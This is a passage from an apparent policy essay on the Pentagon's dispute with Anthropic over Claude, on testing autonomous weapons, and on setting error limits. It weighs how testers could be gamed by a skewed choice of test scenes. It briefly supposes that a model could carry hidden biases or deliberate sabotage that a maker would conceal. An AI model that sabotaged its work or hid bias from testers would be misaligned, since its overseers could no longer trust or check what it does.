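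When Anthropic held to its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The department justified this with its own argument about unpredictability. Michael warned in a memo that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases. In July, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

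This argument is hard to reconcile with the demand to use the same models for every lawful purpose. If testers cannot evaluate a model well enough to trust its maker, they will also struggle to show that it can choose targets. The department could answer that deliberate sabotage is harder to find than ordinary error, because a saboteur would hide it.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. She cited unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and that the department and cloud providers test each new version before use, partly by comparing its answers with human answers. The government did not explain in the record why those tests would miss drift or bias.

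A federal appeals court took a different view on September 25 and upheld a separate exclusion under another law, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the vote was 2 to 1, and the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The majority wrote that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber." Weapons reviewers have the same problem when a recognizer is retrained. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

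The case concerned procurement law and the Constitution, not whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute also has only limited relevance to the munition, which uses a small recognizer for one task that testers can measure. Comparing the error rates of a frontier model and trained crews on the same targets under the same conditions would test Amodei's claim directly.

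### Friendly fire and compressed testing

After President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or "compresses" testing. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces.

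His most original point is that an enemy would have a reason to trick America's "hastily fielded systems" into killing civilians in a host country, which might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An average error rate from ordinary trials would understate this risk, because the enemy would choose when and where the errors happened.

Gallego asked for answers to six questions by June 26. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter. A defense official told the outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

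The official's description of the directive appears to be wrong. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can exercise the required judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. The reply also leaves out testing time, Gallego's main concern. The department could address it by showing how long testers had with the version it plans to field, and how that version performed against an opposing team that tried to provoke friendly fire.

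### Who bears the risk

Amodei and Parnell both appealed to the safety of American troops. Amodei was thinking of troops near a weapon that fails, and refused to provide a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk." Parnell was thinking of troops who have to fight without the weapon, and said that Anthropic's refusal was "potentially putting our warfighters at risk."

| Position | What supporters compare the weapon with | Whose risk they stress | Can later correction replace earlier proof? |
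|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit unpredictable effects | A forecast good enough for a legal judgment | Civilians near the target | No |
| Match confidence to harm | The damage a failure could do in that use | Troops and civilians, as officials weigh them | Only in part; monitoring adds to testing |
| Fewer mistakes than people | The crews or older weapons it would replace | Anyone those crews or weapons would hit by mistake | Only if early results already favor the weapon |
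| Field it, then fix it | An army that waits | Troops who go without the weapon | Largely, if updates are fast |

Better data could narrow this disagreement by showing officials the likely effects of more testing. They might learn, for example, that eight more weeks would probably lead to three soldiers' deaths and prevent one mistaken strike on a bus. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the soldiers' lives against the passengers', and the passengers have no part in that decision.

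### Would an explicit limit help?

Setting an explicit failure limit before testing would give officials a clear reason to reject a weapon that exceeds it. Without one, people under pressure to meet a deadline can accept any test result as good enough.

The Pentagon sets numerical targets for other goals. Hegseth's memo calls for the newest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and for officials to rank many AI projects by speed and impact. If managers have a target for speed but none for reducing wrong strikes, they will probably work harder on speed.

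A fixed limit can become outdated, so Basumallik and colleagues find it understandable that Congress left performance thresholds out of the assessment framework it ordered for AI models. That risk is a good reason not to put one number in a statute, but a weak reason not to set a number for each weapon, since officials could revise it at the next review.

A program office could also manipulate the test to meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the munition mistakes 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles for targets over open country and 1 in 100 near farms. If only 5 percent of the test vehicles are near farms, the average error rate is about 1 in 1,450 and the munition passes. If half are near farms, the rate is about 1 in 200 and it fails. The office could also raise the score threshold for the test and let crews lower it again in the field.

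Reviewers can make both tricks harder by setting a separate limit for each kind of terrain, adding a limit on missed tanks and locking the score threshold. They won't prevent every trick, but they can check whether the mix of test scenes is representative. Written limits are still useful, because without them nobody can show that a weapon fell short.

Analysts could best settle this argument by comparing approved weapons that had to meet a preset limit with those that did not. If both groups exceeded their tested error rates in the field equally often, the limits would not be helping. Analysts could use the Senate committee's repository for this comparison.
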